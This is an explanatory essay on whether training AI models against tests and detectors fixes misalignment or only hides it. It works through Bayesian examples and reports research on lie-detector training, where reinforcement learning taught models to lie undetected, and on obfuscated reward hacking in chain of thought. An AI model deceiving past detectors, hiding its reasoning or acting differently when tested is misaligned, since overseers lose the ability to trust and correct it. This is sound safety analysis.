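In the models so far, an overseer chooses from a fixed pool and discards any patch that fails her review. AI developers mostly rely on training instead, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps that improve a training score. If a detector contributes to that score, training changes a failing candidate until it passes instead of discarding it.

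During training, a flawed candidate can start to pass because it has lost the flaw, or because it still has the flaw in a form that the detector misses. A filter on a fixed pool can raise the share of candidates with hidden flaws only by removing other candidates, but training can create new hidden flaws.

### Redrawing and training on the test

A thought experiment from 2025 compares two ways of using the same test. Developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one whose aims match theirs, but only 10% of the ideas work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small adjustment to any misaligned model that fails the test would let it pass while still misaligned.

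Suppose the developers pick an idea at random, train a model and run the test only at the end. If the model fails, they discard it and draw another idea. The odds that a new model is aligned are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A model that passes therefore has even odds, or a 50% chance, of being aligned.

Now suppose they train the models with a penalty for failing the test. The same calculation no longer applies, because the models that pass aren't a random sample of those that would have passed anyway. If training makes only the small adjustment, every misaligned model passes and the chance of alignment stays at 10%.

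| What happens to 100 models | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers discard failures | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Training adjusts failures until they pass | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is a guess about how training would change the models, and it could be wrong.

The same thing can happen with people. Someone who wants to give a prize to a French speaker might stop strangers without warning and ask them to translate a sentence. The ones who succeed probably speak French. But if she advertises the sentence in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

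### How many repairs have to be genuine

Let the repair rate q be the probability that training makes a misaligned model that fails the test aligned, and not merely able to pass. Of the 100 models, 81 are misaligned and fail. If the aligned models stay aligned, then after training

aligned share = 0.10 + 0.81q.

This is 10% if no repairs are genuine and 91% if all of them are. It reaches 50% when about 49% of repairs are genuine, so in this example training on the test beats redrawing if at least half are.

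Redrawing gives a worse result if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass. The odds of alignment then rise from 1:99 to 2:99, which is a 2% chance. Seven such tests with independent errors would multiply the original odds by 128 and raise the chance to 56%, though tests with shared blind spots would raise it less. If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, developers would need nearly 120 training runs on average to get one model through all seven.

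With a single weak test of this kind, training on it needs a repair rate of only about 2% to match redrawing. The test is such a poor filter that the developers lose almost nothing by training on it instead. But anyone who expects only 1% of ideas to work may also expect genuine repairs to be rare.

### Redrawing that turns into training

Validation means using a test only to check finished models. When a model fails, developers rarely draw the next one at random, because they look at what failed and change it. Suppose that after each failure they try a variation on the same idea with probability t, and otherwise draw a new idea. A variation doesn't affect whether the model is aligned, but it gives the model a new chance of passing.

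If a model passes on any one try with probability p, the chance that its idea produces a pass before the developers abandon it is

p + (1 − p)t × p + [(1 − p)t]² × p + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)t).

With p = 0.9 for aligned ideas and 0.1 for misaligned ones, the likelihood ratio falls as t rises.

| Chance of varying a failed idea | Likelihood ratio | Aligned share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% |
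| 50% | 5.2 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Developers who keep revising one idea until it passes are training on the test by hand. This calculation ignores the possibility that some of their revisions fix the real problem. In ordinary machine learning, validation scores are usually much more trustworthy than training scores, probably because people make dozens of revisions while training makes millions.

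### A better pool can outweigh a worse test

A published reply to the thought experiment accepts Bayes' rule but points out that training on a test changes both of the numbers that go into it:

odds that a passing model is aligned = base odds under that training × likelihood ratio under that training.

The base odds come from the base rate, the share of models that are aligned before testing. Suppose training on the test raises the base rate from 10% to 60%, but also teaches every misaligned model to pass, so that the ratio falls from 9 to 1. The base odds rise from 0.11 to 1.5, a factor of 13.5, which outweighs the ninefold fall in the ratio. Passing models are now aligned 60% of the time, compared with 50% under redrawing. If the base rate had risen only to 40%, redrawing would have been better.

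The reply suggests that the base rate might rise that much because a test could help most early in training, while the model is too weak to get around it and its values haven't settled. Later, the same pressure might only teach the model to pretend. This is speculation about how values form in training, and the 60% is only an illustration.

The ratio can also fall below 1, meaning that misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. Suppose training penalises models for admitting mistakes. A mostly aligned model may struggle to hide its few faults, while a misaligned model can deny everything. Passing would then be evidence against alignment, and redrawing until a model passed would be worse than taking the first one drawn.

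#### The cost of discarding models

Redrawing is expensive because only 18% of models pass in the original example, so developers need 5.6 training runs on average. A company that can afford three runs has a 55% chance of getting no model that passes. If it then releases the last model that failed anyway, the overall chance that the released model is aligned is about 23% instead of 50%. In the 60% case, every model passes and one run is enough, which matters a lot if a run costs billions of dollars.

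#### Knowing whether it worked

A test that stays out of training also provides information about the base rate. With these error rates,

share of models that pass = 10% + 80% × base rate.

An 18% pass rate therefore implies a base rate of 10%, and a 58% pass rate implies 60%. But once training has taught every model to pass, the pass rate is the same whether developers raised the base rate to 60% or left it at 10%, so they can't use it to tell whether the base rate has risen.

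Holding a second test out of training would help. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, its errors are independent, and training on the first test doesn't affect it. Of the models that pass it, 93% are aligned if the base rate rose to 60%, and 50% if it stayed at 10%. The pass rate on the second test shows which of these happened. If both tests were kept out of training, 90% of the models that passed both would be aligned, but it would take about 11 runs to get each one, instead of 1.7 when the base rate is 60%. The reply's favourable case therefore produces a higher share of aligned models in fewer runs, provided that the large rise in the base rate is real and the second test stays informative.

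### When ideas succeed or fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. But the same community comes up with most of them, and a developer's successive runs may differ only in details. Alignment could also turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that none do.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that every idea works with probability 20%, and otherwise none work. The base rate is still 10%. If ideas can work, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. If no idea works, the developers still get a pass eventually, because the test wrongly passes one misaligned model in ten. Redrawing until something passes therefore gives an aligned model about 35% of the time.

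A pass takes 3.8 runs on average if ideas can work and 10 if they can't, so it is much more likely that ideas can work when the pass comes early than when it comes late.

| Run on which a model first passes | Chance that ideas can work | Chance that this model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 50% |
| 5 | 54% | 38% |
| 10 | 31% | 21% |
| 20 | 6% | 4% |

From the fifteenth run on, a model that passes is less likely to be aligned than an untested model was at the start. A developer who ignored the earlier failures and treated each passing model as having a 50% chance of being aligned would be badly overconfident.

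In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Redrawing until a model passes then gives a 10% chance that it is aligned, no better than the pessimistic guess about training on the test. The test is still useful to a developer who is willing to stop. A model that passes on the first run has a 50% chance of being aligned, and a series of failures is a reason to look for different ideas or give up. The reply to the thought experiment likewise recommends using several runs to learn which ideas are bad, instead of just waiting for one to pass.

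### The dispute about training under oversight

Researchers disagree about how often training against a detector repairs a flaw rather than hides it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that optimising against a detector of misaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. In the terms used here, he is claiming that the repair rate is below 1.

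That is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether the rate is 0.9 or 0.1. A pessimistic conclusion also requires assuming that training can hide a flaw more easily than remove it. This could become more likely as systems grow more capable, because they have more ways to behave well under observation without sharing their overseers' aims.

Christiano's hope that a roughly corrigible system will improve with each round of correction relies on a different assumption, that overseers find flaws while they can still fix them. Suppose a system has 10 hidden flaws. In each round of training, overseers find and fix a fraction c of the hidden flaws, and training adds an average of 0.5 new ones. The number of hidden flaws settles at 0.5/c, where fixes and additions balance. It falls from 10 to 2.5 if c is 20%, but rises to 25 if c is 2%.

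A system that reports its own faults unprompted has a higher c, so partial corrigibility could lead to more corrigibility. If the system conceals its faults, c is lower, and in this example further training makes the system worse. The software data discussed earlier give some support to the hope that visible flaws lead overseers to hidden ones, at least when the flaws are accidental.

In their behavioural selection model (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat training as selection among possible motives according to the behaviour each produces. Motives with equal pass rates keep their prior odds, which is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1.

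For example, suppose that before training there is a 30% chance that a model wants what its developers intend, a 10% chance that it plays along for other reasons, and a 60% chance that it is openly disobedient. The sincere and pretending models each pass a test 95% of the time, and the disobedient one passes 5% of the time. If the model passes three independent tests, the chance that it is openly disobedient falls almost to zero, and the chance that it is sincere rises to about 75%. Passing a hundred more tests of the same kind would leave that chance at about 75%, because sincere and pretending models pass equally often and the odds between them stay at 3 to 1.

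The result depends on the prior odds and on selection not favouring one route out of disobedience over another. If training instead converts disobedient models, three quarters of the conversions must be sincere to reach the same 75%. If half are sincere, the final chance is 60%, and if a quarter are, it is 45%. So a developer using this model has to know which motives training tends to produce, and can't learn that from a pass on behavioural tests.

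These views could all be right about different systems. Overseers might repair most flaws in a weak model whose mistakes are easy to see, but hide most of them in a later model that can tell what they are checking. The thought experiment can't show whether or where this change happens, but experiments on training with detectors provide some evidence.

### An experiment with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a language model honest or teaches it to lie undetected. They built about 65,000 examples, each with some background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive if the background information directly contradicts it. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and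 the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

The experiment used 5% of the examples, with correct labels, to train a detector that reads a language model's internal activity. The detector then helped to label the remaining examples. The simulated labellers preferred a lie if they didn't notice it, and they noticed it only when the detector raised an alarm. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1.

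These points determine how often the simulated labellers choose the lie over the truth. Under the paper's formula, they choose it 73% of the time when the detector misses it and 12% of the time when the detector catches it. The paper gives the second figure as 5%, which doesn't match its formula. The detector has no other role in training.

#### Detector accuracy

Raising the detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more lies. The detector caught around 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers, and around 91% when it wrongly flagged about 1%. Across all the settings tested, it caught between 35% and 99.8% of lies.

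If the model couldn't change which lies it told, a fairly weak detector would be enough to make honesty the better strategy. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, a lie earns an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, compared with 1 point for the truth. Telling the truth scores higher on average as long as the detector catches more than a third of lies.

#### Results by training method

Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on the labelled examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new answers to each question and reinforces those that score well with a reward model trained on the same labels. Only GRPO lets the model explore answers outside the original data.

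| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the original data | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The table shows three trained models examined in detail. More generally, GRPO produced deception rates above 85% when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, and nearly all the deceptive answers passed the detector used in training. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

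A fixed-pool model predicts DPO's results much better than GRPO's. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the simulated labellers choose the lie about 30% of the time. A model that copied their choices would lie at the same rate, and models trained with DPO lied at about that rate or less. Models trained with GRPO lied far more often. Since an average lie would have lost points, the high rate implies that training changed the kind of lie the model told.

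The jump also shows that the repair rate can vary within a single training method. With GRPO, when the share of lies caught fell from 90% to 70%, the result went from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

#### Keeping the model close to its starting point

GRPO included a KL penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and the deception rate fell towards zero as the penalty got stronger. The penalty had a much smaller effect with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

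Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail when scores have heavy tails. The penalty worked here, but the starting model was already fairly honest, so staying close to it kept the trained model honest. A penalty of this kind would preserve a bad starting model's behavior just as well. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, because recent training methods for reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

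Many of the deceptive answers from GRPO scored below the alarm level but still higher than truthful answers, so a lower alarm level could have caught some of them, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

#### How far the results carry over

The experiment is a hard test in one respect, because its labellers reward undetected lies more than the truth. Developers may do this by accident when people prefer pleasing answers and can't check them. If labellers were indifferent between the truth and an undetected lie, training would push a model less towards lying.

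The test was easy in other respects, because the detector learned from the same kind of examples it later judged, and lies were clearly defined. A model in real use might deceive people in ways that no training example covers. All the results come from a single dataset with simulated labellers, and another AI model, GPT-4o, counted the lies. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences between deception rates may not be meaningful, but the gap between 8% and 93% is.

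Detectors that read a model's internal activity become more accurate as models get larger, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. When they gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, deception generally increased, which suggests that more capable training systems could need a better detector to prevent deception.

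They recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies in relevant cases, and combining it with a strong KL penalty, a training method with little exploration and separate monitors that are not used in training. The 90% figure comes from this one setting. The advice about separate monitors is easier to generalise, since only they would let developers check whether the other measures had worked.

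### Keeping the chain of thought out of training

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This monitoring is a useful detector partly because training doesn't usually reward the reasoning directly. If it did, a model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text and misbehave anyway.

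Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising models for reasoning that revealed such plans. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning then changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Baker and colleagues called the result obfuscated reward hacking, meaning that the model still got high scores in unintended ways but its reasoning no longer showed this.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed initial guidelines for the safety documentation developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and graders are programs, often language models themselves, that help set the reward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning.

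This is a statement of good practice, but OpenAI has accidentally departed from it. The company disclosed that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers the evidence that this didn't damage monitoring, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Even so, the accident shows that a policy of keeping a signal out of training needs technical checks to enforce it.

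Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the most direct pressure on it. The model that writes the reasoning also writes the answer, and training on the answer changes both. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, measures how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what the reasoning says. Better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. The researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

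The likelihood ratio of a held-back test can fall even if nobody trains on the test. For example, a clean chain of thought is good evidence that a model isn't planning to cheat if the model can't control its reasoning, but it might be almost no evidence if the model has full control.

#### Using a signal to make decisions

A developer can keep a detector out of the reward and still act on what it finds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment during training and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. Stopping a run and starting again with a different idea is close to drawing a new candidate. Modifying the run until the warnings stop is closer to repeatedly varying a failed idea. How informative the detector's warnings remain after that depends on how many modifications the developers made and whether those addressed the cause.

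Comparing test results with behaviour in real use gives a partial check. OpenAI reports that models that scored better on one evaluation of whether they respected warnings also tended to do better in production. The evaluation was therefore still somewhat useful for comparing models, even though some models behaved differently when tested.

Developers can also refuse to release a model that doesn't meet their standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. If a developer then adjusts the same model against the same review until it passes, passing is weaker evidence that the model meets the standards, unless it also passes a test that wasn't used to make the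 adjustments.
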